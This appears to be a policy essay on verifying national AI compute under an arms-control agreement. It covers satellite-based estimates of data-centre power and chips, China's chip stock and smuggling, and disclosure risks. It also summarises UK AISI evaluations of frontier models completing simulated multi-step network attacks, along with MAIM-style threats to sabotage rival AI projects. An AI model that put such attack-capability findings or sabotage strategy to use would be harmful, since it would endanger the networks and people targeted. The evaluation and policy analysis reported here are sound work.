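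Growth is much more informative when the ordinary explanations for it fail. Suppose the specimen's stock grows 2.5 times again next year, while its AI companies lose half their revenue and many of their chips sit idle. Perhaps one in ten ordinary states would keep buying at that pace, hoping that demand would recover, compared with four in five dashing states. Among the 100 imagined states, that is 8 ordinary and 16 dashing ones, so the estimated probability of a dash rises from 20% to 67%, even though the growth rate hasn't changed.

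Rapid growth can also be weaker evidence of a state's intentions when it comes just before an expected cap. The state has good reason to buy chips before the cap takes effect, whatever it wants them for, especially if negotiators might base its allowance on what it already holds. Both sides might surge in the last year of talks and accuse each other of preparing to break out. A surge that began after the cap took effect would be far harder to excuse.

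The most damaging discrepancy would be declared growth that fell short of deliveries. If suppliers' records showed 900,000 H100e going to the specimen state in a year when its declared stock rose by only 600,000, then 300,000 would be unaccounted for. Some might have failed, gone into storage or left the country, and the state could document this. If it couldn't, the rival would worry more about the slow growth than it would about fast growth.

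## What outsiders can already work out without an agreement

A rival can study company announcements, building permits and commercial satellite images. Governments also have their own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. They keep what they learn from these sources secret, so a rival probably knows at least as much as public estimates show.

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres and explains how it makes its estimates. In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites, which Epoch AI estimated held about 44% of the world's AI compute.

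### From a satellite image to a chip count

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database, researchers start by finding the site. Most of their leads come from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. They come across other sites by accident, such as the new Amazon and Microsoft sites they found while looking for a Meta campus in Ohio. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

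From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse, so researchers check for rows of cooling units, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside a building, though the cables are still visible.

They then measure the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the chips can draw. The researchers count the units and fans, measure the fans' diameter, and put these numbers into a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The formula gives 210.5 megawatts (MW) for this building, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow in its permit.

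Some of that heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so the researchers divide by an overhead to get the IT power, meaning the power of the computing equipment alone. The number of chips is then

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

For chips not made by Nvidia, the overhead is 1.74. When nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI assumes they are the kind the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Finally, Epoch AI converts the chips to H100e by their 8-bit speed.

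The cooling formula could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because an operator can run the same equipment at different settings, but it has been more accurate in practice. Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as a power figure calculated from a reported number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. This test favors the model, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data after larger errors at first. Epoch AI thinks that four out of five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

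The estimates can also fail completely if the researchers misread the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The formula also doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

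Independent sources help catch errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Finding the sites is a bigger problem than measuring them. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide because both the compute at the listed sites and the world total are estimates. Sites under 100 MW probably make up a good part of what is missing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* is more confident about the biggest sites and says the data include most of the record-holders from 2024 to 2028. Outsiders therefore know most about the sites where a state could pretrain a frontier model, and less about the small ones that could serve customers or generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

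### Huawei's site at Horinger

The method is harder to apply in China, where fewer documents are public. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, may be Huawei's largest data centre in the country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its growth building by building, mainly from satellite images.

| Date | Evidence that the building was running | IT power of the site | Compute of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
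| June 2025 | Building 1: fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | Building 4: fans turning, cars parked in front | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | Building 5: fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 | Building 2: forecast | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028 | Building 6: forecast | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

A turning fan leaves coloured smears on a satellite image, because the camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 the researchers also saw water vapour above Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4, so they concluded that Building 4 wasn't fully running. For Building 2 they relied on a local government notice that it had passed its completion checks around 23 September, and allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

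The cooling equipment on the four completed buildings could support 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI checked this against the substation, which can supply 304 MW, and the backup generators, which can supply 230 MW. All three figures describe the capacity Huawei built, so Epoch AI allows for empty racks by multiplying the 286 MW by about 76%, the reported occupancy for the wider Horinger district. The result is almost exactly the 216 MW it forecasts for December.

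Satellites cannot show what percentage of the racks are full. The site would have about 107,000 H100e today if every rack in the running buildings were full, and about 53,000 if half were.

The estimate of 81,000 corresponds to about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each chip, with its share of the other equipment, uses about 1,500 watts. By Huawei's figures, a 910C does arithmetic at about 76% of the speed of an H100 and a 910B at about a third, so the total comes to roughly 82,000 H100e.

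Colossus 2, the largest site by compute, has 1.112 million H100e on 946 MW, according to Epoch AI. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute, because the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 do about two and a half times as much arithmetic per watt as Horinger's chips. An analyst who measured Horinger's power perfectly but assumed that it held Nvidia chips would overestimate its compute by a factor of about two and a half.

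On 1 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised its estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu to 97,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Five days later it cut the figure to 53,000, although its estimate of the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed that the site held about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. It now thinks the site has fewer than a quarter as many, along with 910Bs, the newer 950PR and about 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s. H100e understates the H20's value for inference, so Wuhu may run models much better than the new figure suggests. A verified inventory would have settled which chips the site holds and how well it can run models.

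Ownership is even harder to work out. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a Chinese site larger than Horinger, with an estimated 123,000 H100e on 221 MW. VNET, a data-centre company, runs the campus. Until the end of October, Epoch AI also listed VNET as the owner of the chips. It now names ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, but marks this as speculative. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often can't tell which AI company is renting a site, or how much of it.

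### Permits and company announcements

American companies need a permit for the air pollution from their backup generators. The application often gives the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner, sometimes with blueprints. Generators used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have far too few to supply their full load.

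A permit also shows only what a company may build. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its first data centre in Memphis. Aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. After local residents complained, the company began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

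Announcements can mislead in the other direction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site at Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. A rival that believed the first date would have expected the compute more than a year too early.

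In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about a site's power or the number and type of its chips. Later work has estimated power more successfully than they expected. Epoch AI's model, for example, estimated that Colossus had a capacity of 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure is 300 MW. They were largely right about chip types, as the revision at Wuhu shows.

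### Chip sales and company accounts

An analyst can also start with the chips and work forwards to their owners. Most companies don't disclose how many chips they sell, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing reported revenue among the companies' products, then dividing each product's revenue by an estimated average price. In *AI chip sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia figures, which Nvidia has partly confirmed, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

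The accounts of Chinese firms are less useful. Huawei, for example, expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Dividing this by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips gives $8,000 a chip. But an outsider can't calculate the number of chips from the revenue without knowing the real price and whether the revenue figure includes chips in Huawei's own data centres.

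Outsiders can use a company's accounts to rule out some sources of chips. Nvidia says in its annual report that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and it assumes no data-centre sales there in its forecasts. If more Nvidia chips turn up in China, they probably came by a route other than Nvidia's own sales.

### Electricity

Chinese cities publish some electricity figures. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab's data centres used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85.2% more than a year earlier. Six months have about 4,340 hours, so the average draw was about 920 MW. If cooling and other losses added 30% to the computers' own power use, the computers drew about 710 MW.

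At Horinger's ratio of about 480 H100e per megawatt, that would support 340,000 H100e running at full power. Epoch AI reports that data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity, so the city could have between 420,000 and 560,000 H100e. This is a ceiling because the figure also includes ordinary servers that store files and run websites. The VNET site and two more of the same size would fit under it.

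Better electricity data might also show when a state was training a model. The chips in a pretraining run work in step, so their demand for power rises and falls together. The industry newsletter Keel Infra reports that training clusters can push demand as much as 50% above design capacity for a split second. Inference for thousands of unrelated customers should produce a smoother load. A utility with fast enough meters could probably tell the two apart, unless the operator used batteries to hide the swings.

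A rival could not tell from satellite images exactly when a training run began, because the images come days or weeks apart. The Federation of American Scientists finds that they are much better for following construction than for following activity inside a finished site. In the specimen, the fans at Site 2 would start turning when the declared run began on 1 March if the site had been idle, but nothing visible from outside might change if it had already been serving customers.

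### Reporting laws

Several laws already make AI developers report to governments, but they make very little about compute public.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market, including Chinese and American ones. Developers must record the compute and time used in training and estimate the energy consumed. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, can demand the records. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP in training. The public gets only a summary of the training data and a list of models that the Commission considers to pose systemic risks. GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so a rival learns almost nothing about a new model's size from seeing it on the list.

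An EU rule requires all but the smallest data centres to report their energy use each year. The reports go into a European database, but the public sees only figures combined across many sites.

California's SB 53 law has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest must publish their safety procedures and a report with each new model, but these don't have to include the compute used. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so Californian officials may know about a powerful model before its release. The state exempts these reports from public-records requests. New York has passed a similar law.

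President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest the United States came to a declaration of compute. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. Those reports were confidential too, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China requires companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator, which publishes the names of approved services but not their training compute.

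The information these laws make public includes no chip totals or training schedules. If a rival stole the confidential files, it could learn the compute and training time of any model on the EU market. For a large model, it might also learn before training ended that the run was about to pass the threshold.

### How much compute China has

For a whole country, the best-known public estimate comes from ChinaTalk, which added up every way that Chinese companies could have obtained chips.

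| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models and got nearly the same total. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished. ChinaTalk still claims confidence only within an order of magnitude, a much weaker claim than the 90% range suggests.

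A reader of the article pointed out a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. Trivium China (2026) gives a consistent figure, with Inner Mongolia at 277,000 petaFLOP per second, or about 17% of the national total. The speech's figure equals about 1.6 million H100e if the government counts 16-bit operations, as the industry often does, or half that if it counts 8-bit operations.

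ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million, so the 16-bit reading fits well. But the official count may leave out smuggled chips, and outsiders don't know how local officials collected the numbers or whether they counted idle machines. The same figure in a treaty declaration would come with a defined unit and an inspection.

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the stock inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated their number in two ways. The first starts from criminal indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. The second estimates how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how many each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90%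 range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators detect. Assuming all 300,000 alleged H100e were real, the true total would be 375,000 if investigators had found 80% of it, or 3 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI's central guess is a detection rate of about 25%, based partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A single new case can also change the estimate. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro.

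Outsiders can detect possible chip diversion by comparing two sets of records, as one of the largest alleged cases shows. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though nobody has proved it. A transfer log would automate this comparison for every buyer.

Epoch AI says its 660,000 H100e would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 1.9 million H100e in the country. The three totals of 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 million are close but not independent, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI. A mistake in those numbers would affect both estimates.

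Forecasts are less precise. One forecast is that China will acquire about 670,000 B300-equivalents for inference in 2026, with a 90% interval of 300,000 to 1.2 million. This unit, based on Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chip, measures how well chips run models rather than their arithmetic performance, so the forecast can't simply be added to the totals above. Since the high end is four times the low end, a rival that relied on this forecast wouldn't know whether China's purchases were speeding up or slowing down.

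### Compute rented abroad

ChinaTalk calls its estimate of rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties". The biggest item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in south-east Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

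Distance from China doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to Chinese developers using this compute for large training runs. The delays that slow training are those between the chips in a run, and those chips can all be in Johor. ChinaTalk doubts that developers could do such runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign site. A reader objected that the distance shouldn't matter much and thought that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

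A declaration of China's compute stock might leave all of this out, because Oracle owns the chips. Inspectors could confirm every chip in China and still miss about a million H100e, more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. To close the gap, the agreement would have to make states report who uses their data centres as well as who owns them.

The United States could learn much of this without China's consent by making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024, and ChinaTalk wants the government to adopt one. For data centres that American companies don't run, Washington would need help from host countries such as Malaysia, or from Nvidia.

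### What each side can already see

Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where local governments put permits online and listed companies report what they spend. Executives also talk publicly about their largest projects, and Musk has posted details of xAI's sites several times. A Chinese analyst can use these public sources to follow the growth of Colossus 2 or Stargate almost month by month.

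American analysts looking at China have the same satellite images but fewer documents. They rely on local government notices, tender documents, the share prospectuses of smaller chipmakers and official totals in an undefined unit. They also have to guess how much smuggling occurs, since Chinese buyers have reason to hide it.

Washington would probably learn more from verification about the size of China's compute stock than Beijing would learn about the size of the American one, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return. The imbalance shouldn't be exaggerated, however, because the high end of ChinaTalk's range for China is about 2.7 times the low end, and Epoch AI's ranges for some leading American developers are as wide. Neither government can learn the other country's training schedule from public sources unless a company chooses to reveal it.

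### How good the estimates were in 1987

The INF Treaty is one case in which outside estimates can be compared with verified figures. Each superpower declared its banned missiles by type and location, and inspectors checked the lists.

Before the treaty, American officials had publicly counted 441 launchers for the SS-20, the Soviet missile that most alarmed western Europe. The Soviet declaration listed 405 deployed SS-20s as of 1 November 1987, 8% fewer. The dates differed, so part of the gap may have been a real reduction. The declaration added little to what satellites had already shown about deployed missiles.

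The Soviet Union also declared 245 SS-20s that weren't deployed. Satellites could hardly have counted most of these, since they can't see a spare missile in a shed. American agencies had disagreed by hundreds over the total number of missiles, and critics argued in the Senate's 1988 debate on the treaty that the Soviet Union was hiding some. The declaration and inspections added a great deal here, although they couldn't completely rule out a hidden store.

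The Soviet Union's declaration under the INF Treaty left out some SS-23 missiles, which the treaty banned, because it had transferred them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before signing. East Germany revealed in 1990 that it had them. A compute declaration could similarly leave out chips that a state's companies rent or store in another country.

Outsiders can find large data centres and estimate their power fairly well, as they can with the deployed missiles. The chips inside are harder to count, like the missiles in storage. If outsiders knew the specimen's stock only as well as ChinaTalk knows China's, they would place it between about 640,000 and 1.7 million H100e, and the declaration would replace that range with a single figure of one million. They would probably have found Site 1 and could estimate its power to within a factor of 1.4, but they might be wrong about its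 chips. They would be unlikely to learn that a 90-day run had begun at Site 2 on 1 March.

| Kind of data | Public estimate | Error | What verification would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of sites | Listed sites hold about 45% of world AI compute | 30–78% | Smaller and unlisted sites |
| Power of one site | Horinger: 170 MW | Usually within a factor of 1.4 | A little precision |
| Chips at one site | Horinger: 81,000 H100e | Up to 2.5 times if the chip type is wrong; more if racks are empty | Exact types and numbers |
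| Chips inside China | 1.6–1.9 million H100e | Depends on smuggling and the official unit | A firm total, unless some sites stay hidden |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million | Most of the answer, from matching transfers to inventories |
| Compute China rents abroad | About 1 million H100e | 600,000–1.8 million | Nothing, unless the agreement covers users as well as owners |
| China's new compute in 2026 | 670,000 B300-equivalents for inference | 300,000–1.2 million | Dated deliveries by chip type |
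| Large training runs | Company statements and leaks | Weeks to months on dates; no figure for many runs | Site, chips, start date and planned length |
| Division between training and inference | Spending figures for a few companies | No measured figure for any country | Chip-hours by use, if the rival sees the register |

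## Which disclosures would matter in a conflict

A rival can learn a lot from verification without becoming more likely to win a conflict. A disclosure's value to the rival depends on whether the rival already knew the information, whether it changes a decision, whether the rival can act on it in time, and how quickly it becomes outdated.

The table ranks seven disclosures by these tests, from most to least dangerous. The order is a judgement about a state like the specimen and assumes that the rival sees each fact in full and immediately.

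| Rank | Disclosure | Decision it could change | Can the rival act in time? | Goes stale in | Already known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a site depends on | Whether a threat against the site would work | Yes | Years | Only what shows from outside |
| 2 | Spare capacity | Whether to force a crisis now | Yes, if a dispute is already under way | Weeks | Hardly at all |
| 3 | Military use, site by site | Which sites matter in a war | Yes | A year or more for ownership, hours for workloads | A little |
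| 4 | Size and dates of runs | When to apply pressure or speed up its own models | Often | Months | Rarely, unless a company talks |
| 5 | National total | How much to build, and how tight to make export controls | Slowly, over a year or two | About a year | Within a factor of two or three |
| 6 | Growth | The same | Slowly | About a year | Roughly |
| 7 | Locations of large sites | Where to look | Yes | Years | Mostly |

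### Weak points and spare capacity

Some of the equipment a data centre needs to run can't be replaced quickly. Satellite images can show some of this equipment, but an inspector inside might also learn which backups work and how long repairs would take.

The chips' location comes first because it could decide whether a threat against a site is credible, and because it stays true as long as the building stands. Site 1 holds half of the specimen's stock. Losing it for 180 days would cut the state's compute by 90 million chip-days, five times what the declared run uses. A rival confident of causing such a loss would expect to gain more from a conflict, which is the kind of harm included in Coe and Vaynman's model.

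Verifiers can check a limit on chips or training runs without this information, so negotiators can leave it out of every declaration, as the specimen does. The risk is that inspectors could see the equipment on their way to the chips. Agreed routes and fixed cameras would reduce that risk.

Spare capacity means the chips a government could quickly switch to its own purposes. There may be a lot of it, because final training runs use only a small share of a developer's compute. Suppose that, of the 800,000 H100e outside the specimen's declared run, 100,000 are idle, 300,000 are running experiments and 400,000 are serving customers. The government could take over 400,000 without cutting off any customers. A second state could also declare a million H100e and a run on 200,000 of them, but if it had 700,000 serving customers, 100,000 running experiments and none idle, it could take over only 100,000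 without cutting off customers.

A rival that knew how much compute each state had to spare would have a reason to force a dispute with a state that had little and avoid one with a state that had plenty. Britain refused inspections between the wars because of a similar worry about its low stocks. A state with plenty to spare might want to publish the fact to discourage its rival. If such states did, a rival could infer that a state that stayed silent had less.

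Disclosing spare capacity matters less than disclosing weak points because spare capacity changes quickly. One popular new product could use up the idle chips within weeks. Idle chips also help only if the government has a good model and military work for it to do.

### Civilian and military use

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that inspectors couldn't establish how a state divides its AI between civilian and military use. In their example, one model can draft a legal brief in the morning, write a phishing campaign at noon and help design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this example. They conclude that the United States should restrict China's access to chips and refuse AI arms control altogether.

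The example is a good objection to an agreement banning military AI but a weaker one to a cap on chips, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what they are running. It also shows why knowing the current workload is of little use to a rival, since the operator can change it within hours.

Information about ownership stays useful for longer. If the declaration showed that the defence ministry ran Site 4, the rival would know where to send its spies and what to watch or attack in a war. Knowing only that the military held a tenth of the country's compute would help the rival much less, because it wouldn't know where that compute was.

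Disclosing civilian use could also prevent a conflict. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and the United States wrongly concluding that China is surging ahead. American officials might then set sabotage plans in motion. A verified record of civilian customers would give them a reason to wait.

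### Whether military power follows the chips

The national compute total ranks only fifth, although Lennart Heim argues in a RAND commentary that compute is the main measure of power in AI. He expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025 but thought this mattered less than it seemed, because the United States could run far more copies and use them throughout its economy, including in research. He considers the gap between the best models neither permanent nor decisive. If the United States keeps its advantage in total compute, he argues, that advantage would compound as AI raises productivity and funds more AI.

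His figures are rough. His text gives the United States a tenfold lead, but the accompanying chart shows a lead of about sixfold, with 77% of the total in the United States and 12% in China. He also says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through an intermediary, in breach of export controls. He estimates that these dies have the computing power of about a million H100s, far more than estimates of smuggled chips at the time. A verified total would include such chips regardless of how they were obtained.

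In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) reject the assumption behind many American controls that AI's danger to national security grows in proportion to the compute used to train it. They think officials chose compute because they can count chips and license their export, and then lost sight of the harm they meant to prevent.

Some military uses of AI don't need a frontier model. Ukraine's army already runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer that Gupta and Reddie rate at about a fourteenth of an H200's computing power. Someone in China has also compiled a set of images, called Zhousidun, for training a model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. If such systems let weapons costing thousands of dollars destroy equipment costing millions, the defender loses more than it can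 afford to replace.

A compute declaration would cover very little of the computing power carried by drones. At 14 Jetsons to one H100e, 140,000 drones with one Jetson each would carry about 10,000 H100e. That is 1% of the specimen's stock, and none of it would be in a data centre.

These cases show that a state can build effective weapons with little compute, but not that a state gains nothing from having a great deal more. Heim writes about how many models a country can run, while Gupta and Reddie mostly criticize thresholds for training them, so both arguments could be right. They disagree more directly about what wins conflicts. Heim has in mind a long economic competition, in which a tenfold advantage has time to build up, while Gupta and Reddie have in mind a war in which one side can cheaply wear down the other's ships and aircraft.

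### What the hacking tests show

Hacking lies somewhere between these cases, because it is a military use of AI that does draw on frontier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) help separate the effect of a better model from that of more chips. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports on models attempting a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds a newer Anthropic model, announced in April 2026.

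| Model | Tokens allowed | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 |

On this test, Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when given ten times as many tokens. Mythos Preview, which came out two months later, completed about six more steps than Opus 4.6 with the same token allowance, which roughly matches the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Model improvements over eighteen months had a much larger effect, raising the average number of steps nearly sixfold at a fixed allowance.

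Running a single attack also takes few chips. One H100e can produce about 250 tokens a second under the assumptions used earlier for inference, so it could produce 100 million in less than five days. With the same model, a state with 20,000 H100e could make about 4,300 attempts of this size a day, and the specimen state about 216,000. If both states used the same number of tokens per attack, the one with the better model would usually do better against any one network, however many chips its rival had. The state with more chips could attack many more networks at once, or check more of its own software for weaknesses.

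Chips still matter, because better models gain more from extra compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the longest hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Raising the token allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14 for the newest models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for an earlier one. The gap between them grew from about an hour and 20 minutes to 10 hours. A state with both the best model and a large stock of chips would therefore have a bigger advantage than either alone would suggest.

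The number of chips may matter more for longer projects. AISI finds that an AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. If that pattern continues, work that takes a human team years could occupy thousands of chips. But extra compute helps most where a model can check its own results, as in coding and hacking. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual allowance.

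These tests had no defenders, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected network. The steps also vary in difficulty. The best run in the earlier study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that these would have taken a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack.

A compute declaration might miss the improvements that matter most. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before. A rival counting large training runs could easily have missed the change, since the developer was still working on the same model.

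A lead in model quality doesn't last long, however. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. But later open models may not stay that close. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was well below the newest frontier models.

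A verified total of national compute would seldom decide a crisis that lasts weeks, because it would affect how many chips the rival bought or how tightly it controlled exports, and a new large data centre takes up to two years to build. In an arms race lasting several years, especially one in which both sides had similar models, the total would rise to second or third in importance among the disclosures. Growth in compute would stay just below it, because growth can be calculated from two annual totals and is weak evidence of what the state intends.

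### Sites, schedules and the threat of sabotage

A list of a country's data centres would matter least of the disclosures considered here, because outsiders can already find most of the largest sites. It would matter more if it included a small military site that the rival had missed.

Some strategists want large sites to be visible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They argue that the first state to control it might be able to dominate all the others, so rivals would sabotage its project before it finished. If every state expected this, none would try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. They describe it as a situation that may soon exist between the great powers, and say they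 are not calling for attacks.

The threats would escalate from covert interference to open attack, giving the target chances to back down. To keep deterrence stable, the proposal calls for states to talk to each other about verification, build data centres far from cities, and observe each other closely enough to tell a dangerous project from a consumer service. An attack on a remote data centre would kill fewer civilians, so the threat of one would be easier to believe.

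Under MAIM, a disclosure that made conflict more attractive to the rival could still keep the peace, as long as both sides were exposed to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other and enough ability to sabotage it. American sites are easier to study from public records than Chinese ones, so exchanging site lists might make the two countries' exposure more equal.

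Better protection of sites could also make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a reason to leave projects somewhat exposed, but a rival that knew exactly how to stop a site might be tempted to act early.

Arnold accepts the aim of MAIM but doubts that either side could see enough for it to work. He considers chips and data centres poor guides to progress, and cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that was built with far less infrastructure than American companies used and surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to respond, and monitoring many laboratories would strain any intelligence service. Spying to check on a rival's progress could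 turn into stealing its methods.

He worries most about two kinds of mistake. A false alarm could set off an attack and retaliation, while a missed breakthrough could leave one state dominant. Under that pressure, a government that thought its rival was about to strike might strike first. Verified data would help prevent false alarms, since a chip-use register could show that a new cluster was serving customers. It would help much less with missed breakthroughs, because an inventory doesn't record better algorithms.

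The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to prevent advanced AI development altogether, makes a different criticism in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence needs a line that the other side can monitor and that no one can cross by accident. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he thought would take months and be noticeable. MIRI replies that such research could advance faster than a rival could react. The line also comes very late, and since AI's contribution to research grows gradually, no single moment would clearly justify an attack. Even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task.

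MIRI also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't threaten credibly unless it knows when its rival has crossed the line, and it can't know that without inspections. A negotiated agreement would avoid this problem because the states would have accepted inspections before anyone had to make a threat.

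Sabotage might not stop a project either. A developer can go back to a saved copy of its model, and MIRI expects attacks to cause delays. In two sets of tabletop exercises that a MIRI author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop either. The games had a limited number of players, so they are weak evidence about real governments.

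MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. This would mean giving up some of AI's benefits for longer, and it would make site data far more important. If the line were 300,000 H100e at one location, the specimen's declaration of 500,000 at Site 1 would show that the state had crossed it. The declaration would then trigger a threat, even though it reveals little about capability.

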